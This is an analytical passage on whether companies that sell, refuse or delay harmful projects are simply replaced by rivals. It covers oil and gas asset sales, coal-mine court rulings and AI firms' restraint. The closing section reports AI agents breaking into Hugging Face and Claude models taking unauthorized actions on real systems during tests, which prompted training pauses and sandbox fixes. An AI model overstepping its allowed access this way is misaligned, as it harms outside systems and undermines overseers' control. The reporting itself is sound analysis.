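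Using American data from 2007 to 2016, Shive and Forster (2020) found in *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* that independent private companies emitted about a third of a standard deviation less greenhouse gas than comparable listed companies and were less likely to incur environmental penalties. Private companies with private equity backing were no different from listed ones. These findings suggest that campaigners' common worry about listed companies selling to private ones, which usually disclose less, is partly misplaced.

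However, Shive and Forster compared owners and did not follow assets from one owner to the next. Many of the private energy companies in their data were customer-owned cooperatives, which are unlikely to buy an ageing oil field. Sales can also help if the buyer knows more than the seller about controlling pollution. *Environmental Performance and the Market for Corporate Assets* (Berchicci, Dowell and King, 2017) explored this possibility.

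### Oil deals and climate pledges

Companies under pressure over the climate have sold many polluting assets. Berg, Ma and Streitz (2024), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, estimate that sales since the Paris Agreement have moved 369 million tonnes of greenhouse gas emissions to new owners, shifting the assets from Europe to the rest of the world.

*Transferred Emissions* (2022), by Malek, Baxter and colleagues at the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, examined who bought oil and gas assets between 2017 and 2021. In 298 deals worth $144.9 billion, companies that had promised to end routine flaring (burning the gas that comes up with the oil) sold assets to companies that had not. In 155 deals the seller had a net zero target and the buyer had none, about twice as many as the reverse. In most deals, though, neither side had made any such promise.

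These numbers describe pledges, which are weak evidence that a company is careful. The researchers used the pledges companies held in early 2022, so a seller could count as committed even if it pledged years after the sale.

Malek and colleagues examined three sales, which they chose from the riskier deals and do not present as typical. In July 2021 the American company Apache sold about 2,100 Texas wells, 859 of them inactive, to a small company called Slant. At the rate Slant had plugged wells over the previous ten years, it would need more than 120 years to plug the inactive ones. Apache had been plugging 169 wells a year in the region, so it could have plugged them in about five years.

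The evidence in the other Texas case does not fully support its heading, which states that the sale led to "significantly higher flaring". Oasis Petroleum, the seller, had a flaring rate of 11.7% before the sale, compared with 1.5% for the whole basin. The rate did not fundamentally change under the buyer, while the basin's rate fell by 38%. Oasis might have reduced its flaring as its neighbours did if it had kept the wells, but its record gives little reason to think so.

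### Nigeria

The third sale was in the Niger Delta, where Shell, TotalEnergies and Eni sold an oil block that includes the Umuechem field to a Nigerian company, Trans-Niger Oil & Gas, in January 2021. Satellites had detected almost no routine flaring at Umuechem between 2013 and the sale, but afterwards the field burned about 4.1 million cubic feet of gas a week. The buyer wanted to triple the block's oil output, but higher output alone would not explain the change unless the field had barely been producing before. A community leader elsewhere in the block told reporters that flaring used to happen "once in a while" and now happened two to four times a week, according to Climate Home News' *Gas flaring soars in Niger Delta post-Shell, afflicting communities* (2026).

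Shell completed a much larger sale in March 2025, when Renaissance, a group of four Nigerian companies and a Swiss one, bought its onshore subsidiary. The regulator had at first rejected the deal because it doubted that Renaissance was qualified to run the fields, according to Gas Outlook. Data Desk, a nonprofit research group, used satellite data to compare flaring in the years before and after the sale (Climate Home News, 2026). Average daily flaring rose in 10 of the 13 blocks where satellites detected any, and fell in two. In one block it rose more than twentyfold, and in another by 390%.

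Renaissance had also raised its output by about 100,000 barrels a day to 240,000, an increase of roughly 70%, according to Argus Media's *Nigeria’s Renaissance Africa eyes 500,000 b/d by 2030* (2025). That could explain a good part of the extra flaring, but it is unlikely to explain a twentyfold rise unless most of the new oil came from that block. Renaissance says it has a plan to reduce flaring over several years.

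National figures give mixed support to the idea that new owners are less careful. In 2024 Nigeria flared 12% more gas while producing only 3% more oil. The World Bank attributed three-quarters of the increase to the state oil company and several smaller firms that probably lacked the money or expertise to use the gas, according to Nairametrics' *Nigeria records second highest global increase in gas flaring in 2024* (2025). In 2025, the year Renaissance took over, flaring and oil output both grew by 8%, according to The Whistler's *Nigeria, Eight Others Responsible For 83% Global Flaring*. Flaring per barrel therefore stayed about the same.

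Even a large increase in flaring has a modest effect on the climate compared with burning the oil. Nigeria flares roughly 12 cubic metres of gas for each barrel it produces, which adds about 30 kg of greenhouse gases to the 420 kg or so from burning the barrel. If a new owner doubled the flaring, total emissions per barrel would rise by about 7%. Renaissance's extra output probably matters more, even though some of it displaces oil from other producers. As with BAT's factory in Myanmar, an owner that gets more out of an asset can do more harm than a less productive one.

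People who live beside the flares have a much stronger complaint, because the smoke they breathe increases in proportion to the flaring. Spills also do local harm. Anchorage Daily News' *Big Oil is selling off its polluting assets with unintended consequences* (2023) reported environmentalists' complaints that local companies had been slow to respond to spills at fields they had bought, including at Nembe, where a well leaked for about a month in 2021.

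But the sellers had been poor stewards themselves, so they are a low standard against which to judge the buyers. *How Shell turned a leaking pipeline into profit* (Gaughran, 2026) describes a 97 km pipeline that Shell used for years while knowing it was full of leaks, then sold in 2014. Shell says that theft and sabotage caused most of the spills in the Niger Delta. Eni told investors around the turn of the century that it would stop flaring in Nigeria by 2004, but it was the country's biggest flarer between 2012 and 2022, according to SourceMaterial's *Burning Skies*. It sold its onshore business there in 2024.

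Shell gained from the sale in ways similar to those Duchin and colleagues found in the United States. Soon afterwards it announced that it had ended routine flaring, five years ahead of the World Bank's target date. In the following year it traded about 11 million barrels of oil from two export terminals included in the deal.

### Talisman in Sudan

Talisman Energy, a Canadian company, applied the strong version of the argument to human rights. In 1998 it bought 25% of an oil project in Sudan, where the government was fighting a civil war and driving people off land around the oil fields. When campaigners told it to leave, Talisman replied that a company with lower standards would take its place.

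John Harker, whom the Canadian government sent to investigate, reported in early 2000 that oil was making the war worse and that government aircraft had flown military missions from the project's airstrip at Heglig. Talisman had adopted a Canadian code of business ethics in December 1999. It also paid for clinics and wells, objected to the military's use of the airstrip, and began to publish yearly reports on its conduct, checked by outside auditors. Talisman's presence made the military flights public but did not end them. Its report for 2000 admitted at least four more uses of the airstrip that were not defensive.

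In March 2003 Talisman sold its share to ONGC Videsh, the foreign arm of India's state oil company. Jim Buckee, Talisman's chief executive, had said that the controversy was depressing the share price and that shareholders were tired of following events in Sudan. Production and the government's oil income continued after the sale, so the prediction that someone would take Talisman's place was right.

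It is much harder to say whether ONGC Videsh behaved worse. The company faced little pressure at home and published nothing comparable to Talisman's reports, so outsiders learned less about the project. Fighting around the fields eased, but the new owner can't take credit for that, because the government and the southern rebels had agreed a truce in October 2002, before the sale went through, and they signed a peace agreement in 2005.

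Talisman's own influence was also limited. The Chinese and Malaysian state oil companies together held 70% of the project, and the same joint company ran the fields before and after the sale. The loss of public reporting did matter, and it is the best evidence for Talisman's side. But the reporting was lost largely because the project no longer had an owner that campaigners could embarrass, and Talisman had published little about its conduct in Sudan until campaigners embarrassed it.

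### Selling with conditions and clean-up money

A company that believes its buyer will be careless can require care in the sale contract. The Environmental Defense Fund's *First climate guidance developed for oil and gas merger and acquisition transactions* (2023) announced principles that the group had drawn up with Ceres, which works with investors. The two groups' *Tackling Transferred Emissions* covers checks before a deal, disclosure, targets for cutting emissions and the cost of dismantling old equipment, and includes sample clauses. If this was the first such guidance, climate conditions can't have been common in sale contracts before 2023.

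Sellers have a longer history of paying for clean-up, mainly where the law requires it. Britain and Norway can both make former owners of offshore fields pay if a later owner fails to remove its platforms and wells. When Shell sold a group of British North Sea fields to Chrysaor in 2017, it remained responsible for $1 billion of the expected $3.9 billion in dismantling costs. Australia had no such rule when Woodside sold an ageing production ship and its oil fields to a tiny company in 2016. The buyer collapsed within four years, and the government took over the clean-up and charged the whole offshore industry for it. In 2021 the government made former owners liable for clean-up.

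Under the terms of its Nigerian sale, quoted in Oil Change International's *Shell at it again* (2024), Shell would also lend the buyers up to $1.2 billion and provide up to $1.3 billion more for gas development and some clean-up costs. Shell says that its former subsidiary remains responsible for cleaning up spills, according to JURIST's *Rights group says Shell ‘remains responsible’ for Nigeria oil spills* (2025). But Amnesty International's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that internal Shell documents put the cost of dismantling at $10.9 billion. Even if all of the $1.3 billion went to clean-up, it would cover less than an eighth of that, although the state oil company and other partners would owe part of the bill. Researchers at SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinationals, could not confirm that Shell had set up any fund for dismantling on the leases it sold.

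U.S. states usually require operators to put up a bond or other guarantee for plugging their wells. These guarantees are often too small to ensure that the wells are plugged, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026). Armitage argues in Resources for the Future's *How Do Oil Wells Become Orphans* that regulators should require adequate guarantees from the start of a well's life. This would reduce the incentive for small buyers to abandon wells and for large companies to sell to them.

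Giving a mine's buyer money for clean-up doesn't stop the mining. In 2016 the Swedish state company Vattenfall sold its lignite mines and power stations in eastern Germany to Czech investors and gave them about €1.7 billion in cash to help with future liabilities. Environmental groups had asked Vattenfall to keep the mines and close them, but it sold them without setting a date for their closure. Germany later passed a law to end coal power by 2038 and offered the mines' new owner up to €1.75 billion in compensation.

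### Keeping a mine in order to close it

Three of the world's largest mining companies took different routes out of coal for power stations. Anglo American gave its South African coal mines to its shareholders in June 2021 as a separate company, Thungela, with some starting cash. Glencore kept its mines and promised to wind them down. BHP tried for two years to sell Mt Arthur, a large mine in New South Wales, Australia, then announced in June 2022 that it would keep the mine and close it in 2030.

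As an independent company, Thungela invested in extending its South African mines and in 2023 bought most of Ensham, a coal mine in Australia. Its shares rose more than tenfold in about fifteen months as coal prices soared. In February 2022 acidic water burst from one of its disused mines and killed fish along dozens of kilometres of river. Thungela had inherited the old workings and most of its managers from Anglo American, so the spill isn't clear evidence that the new owner was less careful.

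Glencore argued that selling mines would only move the emissions to someone else's accounts. Its coal output fell from about 140 million tonnes in 2019 to about 114 million in 2023, and in 2022 it shelved plans for a large new mine in Australia. It has promised to close at least twelve mines by 2035. But part of the fall in output came from two Colombian mines that it shut when prices collapsed in 2020. It also bought out Anglo American and BHP at another Colombian mine, and sought permission to extend some Australian ones. In 2024 it considered splitting off its coal business, as Anglo American had done, but kept it after most of the shareholders it consulted said they preferred that, perhaps more for the profits than for the closures.

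Output alone is a misleading measure of the owners' choices. The South African mines' exports fell from about 16.5 million tonnes in 2020 to about 12 million in 2023, a steeper drop than Glencore's, because the state railway could not carry all the coal Thungela wanted to sell. It is fairer to compare what each owner does when it is free to expand. By that measure, Glencore was more restrained than Thungela, though by less than its promises suggest.

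BHP's decision is the clearest example of an owner keeping a mine in order to close it. The mine's permit ran out in 2026, so BHP had to ask for four more years of mining, which it said would give workers and the town time to prepare. A buyer would have had good reason to ask for longer. BHP also remained responsible for restoring the land. But it chose this plan only after failing to find an acceptable buyer, and it sold its shares in several other coal mines.

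Nobody seems to count how often owners close an asset they could have sold, but the known cases are few. Sales are routine. About 8% of the American wells in Armitage and colleagues' data changed operators in a typical year. Sellers also rarely find a buyer with higher standards. Of the 2,995 oil and gas deals that Malek and colleagues examined, only four moved assets from a listed company to a private one with stronger environmental commitments.

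## How courts have tested the claim

Companies and politicians can usually make the replacement argument without having to prove it, but in a court case over a new mine or oil well, opponents can question the company's experts and call their own. In coal cases, opponents object to the greenhouse gases from burning the coal, mostly overseas, and the developer or government answers that customers would otherwise burn the same amount of coal from elsewhere. Lawyers call this claim market substitution, and opponents call it the "drug dealer's defence".

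The nickname is a little unfair to mining companies. A drug dealer is still guilty even if he proves that someone else would have made the sale, because selling the drug is a crime whoever does it. Opening a coal mine is legal with permission, and an official deciding whether to grant it can reasonably ask whether a refusal would reduce emissions.

### Rocky Hill

In 2017 a planning commission refused to let Gloucester Resources dig an open-cut mine at Rocky Hill, in New South Wales. The mine would have produced 21 million tonnes of coal over 16 years, mostly for making steel. The company appealed, and climate change became an issue in the case only because a local group, Groundswell Gloucester, joined it. The New South Wales Land and Environment Court (2019) put the emissions from the mine and its coal at at least 37.8 million tonnes.

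The company's expert, the economist Brian Fisher, put forward both versions of the replacement argument. He said steelmakers have few alternatives to this type of coal, so if Australian mines did not supply it, investors would develop mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. He added that emissions could rise as a result, because Australian mines meet some of the highest environmental standards in the world.

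The chief judge, Brian Preston, rejected the strong version of the claim because the two experts on coal demand agreed that other existing or approved Australian mines could supply the steelmakers. Refusing the Rocky Hill mine was therefore unlikely to push mining abroad.

Preston found the weak version unproved. India was taxing coal and expanding renewable energy, and developing countries might follow Australia's example and refuse new mines. The company also had no evidence comparing the price of its coal with that of the coal that might replace it. Preston concluded that there was "no certainty" that a new foreign mine would make up the lost output. AUSPUBLAW's *Wrong place, wrong time* (2019) says his review of the latest expert evidence allowed him to dismiss the defence.

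These findings don't fit together well. If other Australian mines could supply the steelmakers, they might replace Rocky Hill's coal with coal that does about as much harm per tonne, as the weak version predicts. Preston did not estimate how much they would replace, yet he said that refusing the mine would prevent "a meaningful amount" of emissions. He also asked a lot of the company by looking for certainty, since nobody can be certain about the coal market over 16 years.

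Preston then held that the claim would not justify approval anyway. If a mine's impact is unacceptable, he wrote, it "remains unacceptable regardless of where it is caused". This is clearly right about noise and dust, which harm different people if the mine is somewhere else. His reasoning is harder to accept for climate damage, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it is emitted, and a mine that was certain to displace an identical one would add nothing to total emissions. But Preston was describing a "hypothetical and uncertain" alternative, so his reasoning may not apply if a company proved that another mine would replace its own.

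He could also draw on Urgenda, in which a Dutch court of appeal ordered the government to cut emissions faster. The judges pointed out that if one state could excuse itself because others did nothing, every state could, and no court could provide a remedy. Donald Regan's two-button example illustrates the same point.

Preston said the mine's effects on the landscape and the local community were enough on their own to refuse Rocky Hill, and climate change was only an additional reason. The company did not appeal, so no higher court reviewed his reasoning. According to Environmental Law Australia, a legal website, the state's planning commission rejected the market substitution argument later that year when it refused another large coal mine, at Bylong.

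### Rulings that accepted the claim or left it to a minister

Environmental Law Australia lists cases going back to 2005 in which Australian courts or the national government accepted some version of the claim. The best-known cases concern Carmichael, a huge Queensland coal mine owned by the Indian company Adani. In 2015 Queensland's Land Court heard from economists on both sides and found that the mine would not increase global emissions, because power stations would burn other coal instead. The following year the state's Court of Appeal let a similar finding stand for another mine, Alpha. These findings treated demand for coal as largely independent of its supply, which holds in market models only if buyers barely respond to price or rivals can expand very cheaply.

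Carmichael also needed approval from the national environment minister, Greg Hunt, who reasoned that any net increase in emissions was speculative because it depended on what other coal the mine displaced. A conservation group challenged his approval in the Federal Court and lost in 2016. The judge, John Griffiths, decided that the law allowed Hunt to reason this way, not whether the mine would increase emissions. Pursuit's *Climate change in court* (2019) misdescribes the ruling when it says Griffiths "wasn't persuaded" that the mine would have a net effect on emissions.

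In 2023 Hunt's successor Tanya Plibersek likewise declined to treat emissions from two mine extensions in New South Wales, Narrabri and Mount Pleasant, as a substantial cause of harm to protected places, partly because buyers could get coal elsewhere. A Queensland environmental group challenged her decisions and lost, first before a single judge of the Federal Court and then, in 2024, on appeal. The appeal judges said the law was poorly suited to dealing with climate change, but they could not replace the minister's judgment with their own.

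The type of case therefore explains much of the difference between these rulings and Rocky Hill. In a merits review like Rocky Hill, the court decides in the official's place whether the mine should go ahead. In a judicial review, the court asks only whether the official followed the law, so a minister can win even if the decision relied on an economic assumption that is doubtful but legally permitted. Walker (2019), in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning [2019] NSWLEC 7*, notes that many other leading climate cases have been judicial reviews and that the court has seldom been able to approve or refuse a new coal mine.

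Shell won one of the most important rulings in favour of the claim. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered the company to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030, including those from the fuel its customers burn. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. Shell resells a lot of fuel from other producers, and the judges reasoned that it could meet the target by cutting those sales, which other companies would take over without any fall in emissions. This is plausible for a reseller, because its exit takes no oil off the market, much as CVS took no brand of cigarette off the market when it stopped selling them. The judges did not find that the same would happen if Shell pumped less oil, and they still held that the company had a duty to limit its emissions.

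### False, unproved or irrelevant

Courts may reject the claim because they find it false, because nobody has proved it, or because the law does not let it affect the decision. Only the first kind of ruling is about how markets work, so campaigners who cite a ruling as proof that replacement doesn't happen need to check which kind it is.

An American appeals court came closest to holding that the claim is false. In WildEarth Guardians v Bureau of Land Management (2017), campaigners challenged leases that let two very large Wyoming mines expand. The bureau, which manages federal land, had said that refusing the leases would not change national emissions because the same amount of coal would come from elsewhere. The judges found nothing in the bureau's records to show that other mines could easily fill the gap, or do so at a comparable price. They also called the assumption "irrational" because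 it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. But they rejected only *perfect* substitution, a replacement rate of exactly 1. Under their reasoning, the bureau could still claim that other mines would replace most of the coal if it had evidence. The judges also left the leases in force while the bureau redid its analysis.

In 2020 another American appeals court considered the strong version of the claim. The government had approved Liberty, an offshore oil project in Alaska, after calculating that emissions would be higher without it because foreign producers with weaker environmental standards would supply the oil instead. The calculation left out the fall in foreign consumption that a higher oil price would cause. The court held that the government had to estimate that fall or properly explain why it couldn't, and cancelled the approval. It found the claim unproved without deciding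 whether it was true.

Queensland's Land Court reached a similar result in 2022, seven years after it had accepted the claim for Carmichael. Waratah Coal wanted to build a mine whose coal would release about 1.58 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, and argued that this coal would displace coal of lower quality. The court's president, Fleur Kingham, was not persuaded and recommended that the state refuse the mine. She did not have to overrule the Carmichael decision, because its finding on this point was a factual one based on the evidence in that case. A mining company could still win on this point in Queensland with better evidence than Waratah's.

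In Finch v Surrey County Council (2024), the UK Supreme Court held by three to two that it was unlawful for the council to approve oil wells at Horse Hill, south of London, without assessing the emissions from burning the oil. Lord Leggatt, who wrote for the majority, reasoned that the emissions were an effect of the project because someone was certain to burn the oil once it was out of the ground. He also cited an estimate from a United Nations report that each barrel left undeveloped in one region cuts long-run world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels, which means that other producers replace 0.4 to 0.8 barrels. But the council had to assess the emissions whatever other producers would do. The claim that others would fill the gap could still matter when the council decided whether to approve the wells, which it was free to do after a proper assessment.

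Three months later the High Court in London applied Finch to a planned coal mine in Cumbria. The developer had argued that its coal would replace American coal in European steelworks, and the minister had accepted that the mine would have little net effect on emissions. Coal Action Network, which campaigned against the mine, reports that the challengers' lawyers attacked what it calls the "false argument" that British coal means less mining abroad. The judge cancelled the permission. He found that the planning process had not properly considered the emissions from burning the coal, according to Argus Media's *UK High Court rules Cumbria coal mine permit unlawful* (2024). He also held that the minister could not lawfully assume that the mine would cause no net increase in emissions, but he did not find that it would cause one.

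### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that governments must estimate the emissions from burning oil and gas, including fuel burned abroad, before they allow production, but it found no violation by Norway, the country in the case. American law moved the other way in May 2025, when the US Supreme Court held that the agency that approved a railway for Utah's crude oil did not have to study the effects of the extra drilling and refining. The Court also told lower courts to defer more to agencies on such matters. The ruling will make challenges like WildEarth's harder to win, although it was not about substitution.

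Australia's highest court, the High Court, heard its first climate case in 2026. A local group contested the state's approval of an extension to Mount Pleasant, one of the two mines in the failed Federal Court challenge. The extension would double the mine's output and keep it open until 2048, adding 870 million tonnes of emissions, 98% of them from burning the coal, according to *Australia's High Court Invalidates Coal Mine Expansion On Climate Grounds* (Drugmand, 2026). On 7 October the court ruled three to two that the approval was invalid because the planning commission had not considered imposing conditions to minimize those emissions.

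Supporters of the group celebrated the ruling as a landmark, but Crosby (2026), in *The High Court coal win that may close the door it opened*, calls it narrower and expects a political backlash that could remove overseas emissions from planning decisions altogether. The legal scholar Chris Hilson (2026), in *A New Frontier for Project-Based Climate Litigation*, observes that much of the ruling depends on very specific wording in New South Wales law, but sees important implications for cases elsewhere. A duty to consider conditions does not settle whether rivals would replace the coal. That question could easily return if the commission considers a condition that reduces the mine's sales, because the company could argue that its customers would buy elsewhere.

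A government can count a project's emissions and still approve it, as British ministers did the same month. In January 2025 a Scottish court had cancelled the approval of Jackdaw, a North Sea gas field, because the original assessment left out the emissions from burning the gas. The energy secretary agreed to a new approval on 19 October 2026. *Waiting or Pushing?* (Hilson, 2026) singles out that decision for its treatment of those emissions.

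### What a developer would have to prove

After Rocky Hill, Clayton Utz's *New decision rejects long-standing arguments concerning greenhouse gas emissions* (2019), a law firm's advice to its clients, warned that new mines in New South Wales would need much more robust evidence about the emissions from burning their coal. None of the stricter courts has set out a complete test for market substitution, but together their rulings imply that a developer who relies on it should:

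1. State the project's full emissions before subtracting anything for replacement.
2. Identify the mines or wells that would fill the gap, and show that they have the capacity.
3. Compare their prices with the project's, and estimate how much less buyers at home and abroad would use if the project did not go ahead.
4. If the replacement is supposed to be dirtier, show that the output would come from dirtier producers and not from similar ones nearby.

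The developer has to supply this evidence because it is relying on the claim. It should get credit only for the amount of replacement it can support, but it should not have to prove replacement with certainty, as some of Preston's wording suggests it must. For example, if Gloucester Resources had shown that equally clean mines would replace 60% of Rocky Hill's coal, refusing the mine would still have avoided about 15 million of the 37.8 million tonnes. Opponents who say that a refusal would save all 37.8 million tonnes are also claiming that none of the coal would be replaced, and they should have to support that claim with the same kind of evidence.

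## What rivals did when an AI company held back

AI companies have sometimes withheld a model, refused a customer or paused training for safety reasons. What their rivals did next is the most direct evidence about the replacement argument in AI, although the rivals usually had other reasons for acting.

### Models that companies kept back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. In *Core Views on AI Safety*, the company said it wanted to be thoughtful about demonstrating new capabilities. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. Anthropic released Claude the following March, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

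According to The Atlantic, rumours spread inside OpenAI that autumn that Anthropic was building a chatbot, and OpenAI's leaders released ChatGPT quickly, partly to be first. They did not know that Anthropic was holding back, so its restraint could not reassure them. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, too, one firm's restraint encourages the other's only if the other can see it. The episode shows that another company was able to fill the gap, but it is weak evidence of how OpenAI would have responded to an announced delay.

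Anthropic's delay may still have done some good. ChatGPT hurried Google into releasing its own chatbot, and if Anthropic had released Claude in the summer of 2022, that might have started the same rush a few months earlier.

A less careful replacement did appear that year in image generation. In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, and admitted users gradually from a waiting list while it tested its safeguards. In August the British company Stability AI released a similar system, Stable Diffusion, for anyone to download, with a safety filter that users could switch off. OpenAI dropped its waiting list in September. This fits the strong version of the argument, though Stability AI believed in releasing its models openly and would probably have done so whatever OpenAI did.

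In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had similar tools. A week later OpenAI offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its own model, to vetted security professionals. OpenAI had already begun vetting users for advanced security work in February, so it may have been responding to the same danger rather than to Anthropic's example. The website gentic.news, however, took OpenAI's restricted access as a sign that Anthropic's caution had become a template.

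The restrictions kept such capabilities from the public for only weeks. Later in April OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to ordinary customers, with safeguards against misuse, and the UK AI Security Institute found that it performed about as well as Mythos Preview on tests of cyberattack skills. Anthropic followed on 9 June with Claude Fable 5, which The Next Web describes as a version of Mythos that blocks high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. OpenAI's terms were looser than Anthropic's in April but similar to those Anthropic adopted in June.

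OpenAI was stricter with its next major model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in early August OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities and would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of the model's development and release, and planned to release the most advanced cyber capabilities first to a group of testers and then to more defenders.

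Anthropic and OpenAI thus ended up with similar ways of releasing dangerous models. A race to the top would produce that result, but so would two companies separately trying to avoid blame for a major cyberattack. Restricting a model's most dangerous uses also costs a company fairly little, since it can still sell the model for other uses. Rivals might be much slower to copy a precaution that drove away most of their customers.

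### Google and Project Maven

When a company turns down military work, the customer still has the money and the task, so it has good reason to look for another supplier.

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage with AI, and Google worked on it as a subcontractor. About 4,000 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and around a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. Other contractors were already involved, and Palantir, a data company that has long worked with armed forces, became the main one. In 2024 the US Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the software that grew out of the project. A year later, the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion.

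The weak version of the argument was right about Maven, since the work continued and grew. The strong version is harder to judge. Google had described its part as non-offensive, but American officers said in 2024 that they had used Maven to find targets for air strikes in the Middle East. Google might have resisted that use if it had stayed, though one subcontractor has little control over how the Pentagon uses a whole system. Google's staff had protested because they expected the work to lead to targeting.

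A week after announcing its exit, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. Few companies followed its example. Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril expanded their military AI work, and in 2024 OpenAI removed its general ban on military uses. Google dropped its promise in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and his colleague James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Google was now making a form of the replacement argument, in which authoritarian countries would fill the gap.

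The promise had some effect while it lasted. Google withdrew from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract in October 2018, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. Microsoft won that contract the next year, though the Pentagon later cancelled it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A rival stepped in much faster when Anthropic got into a dispute with the Pentagon. Claude was already running on classified military networks when the two sides began arguing over how it could be used. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out.

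On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that officials normally reserve for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge, Says It Will Race Rivals*. Elon Musk's xAI had agreed earlier that week to let the military use its Grok model on classified systems for any lawful purpose. By May the Pentagon had announced similar agreements with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, among others. In September Fortune reported that the Pentagon was giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and Grok.

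Replacing Claude in the Pentagon's work took longer than signing a contract with a rival, because staff have to move their software to a new model, test it and learn how it behaves. Trump gave the Pentagon six months to phase out Claude, and The Wall Street Journal reported that the military used it during strikes on Iran the day after his order.

It is unclear whether OpenAI was a less careful supplier. The company said its agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It also said it would run the models on its own cloud systems, with its own safeguards and staff. Those limits sound close to Anthropic's, but the contract allowed all lawful uses and relied heavily on existing law to define the exceptions. A change in the law, or a generous reading of it, could therefore widen what the military may do. Atlas Daily concluded that the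 deal allowed a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of American citizens.

Within days OpenAI added wording against intentional surveillance of Americans. Sam Altman, its chief executive, admitted that the rushed announcement had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Anthropic's refusal had drawn public attention to these uses, so it may have improved the terms on which its replacement worked. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's standard without comparable public limits, so the harm ratio depends a good deal on which replacement did most of the Pentagon's work.

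After the refusal, some ChatGPT users switched to Claude in protest, and it rose to the top of Apple's list of free apps that weekend. Customers who reward restraint make it easier for a company to hold back, but the government discouraged this, because a supply-chain designation can cost a company far more than the contract it refused. Other AI companies could see that the Pentagon would punish a supplier for insisting on limits, not just replace it.

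Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because officials had relied on two laws. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

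### The training pauses of 2026

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, nobody was waiting for another supplier. The pauses followed several incidents in which AI agents attacked real computer systems during tests. In the most serious incident, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards. The last pause affected pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The companies' main accounts are OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its later update on Astra, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), and a passage from Amodei's November essay, which StanislavKrym (2026)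 quotes in full in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

| Company | What it paused | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, after the July break-in |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own | Resumed by 31 August |
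| Anthropic | Reinforcement learning in higher-risk environments | Several weeks; most resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

None of these pauses was complete. In August OpenAI continued with smaller training runs, and Anthropic paused only the environments it considered riskier. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that "neither is stopping".

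### Did Anthropic copy OpenAI?

Anthropic does not appear to have followed OpenAI's example, although OpenAI disclosed its pause first, on 18 August, and Anthropic disclosed its own on 31 August. Anthropic said it had paused the higher-risk environments for several weeks and had already restarted most of them. If "several" means at least three, its pause began by about 10 August, before OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI had told reporters on 7 August that it was pausing some work on Astra, which could have influenced Anthropic, but Anthropic had reported three incidents of its own a week earlier.

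Those incidents are the simpler explanation. Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real systems because an outside company had misconfigured a test and left it connected to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute then reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during another test. Both companies had strong reasons to fix their own testing and training systems whatever the other did, because an AI developer whose agents may attack outsiders risks lawsuits, new regulation and harm to the public.

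OpenAI did influence Anthropic in another way, by disclosing its break-in. Anthropic says the disclosure prompted the investigation in which it found its own incidents, and showed that it needed to strengthen the sandboxes, or isolated environments, in which it runs its models. This was a modest race to the top, in which OpenAI's honest reporting of a failure led a rival to take more care.

Employees may also have contributed to the pauses. More than 1,100 staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter asking the American government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result of the letter. But the incidents that preceded the pauses had also prompted the letter, so its separate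 effect is hard to measure.

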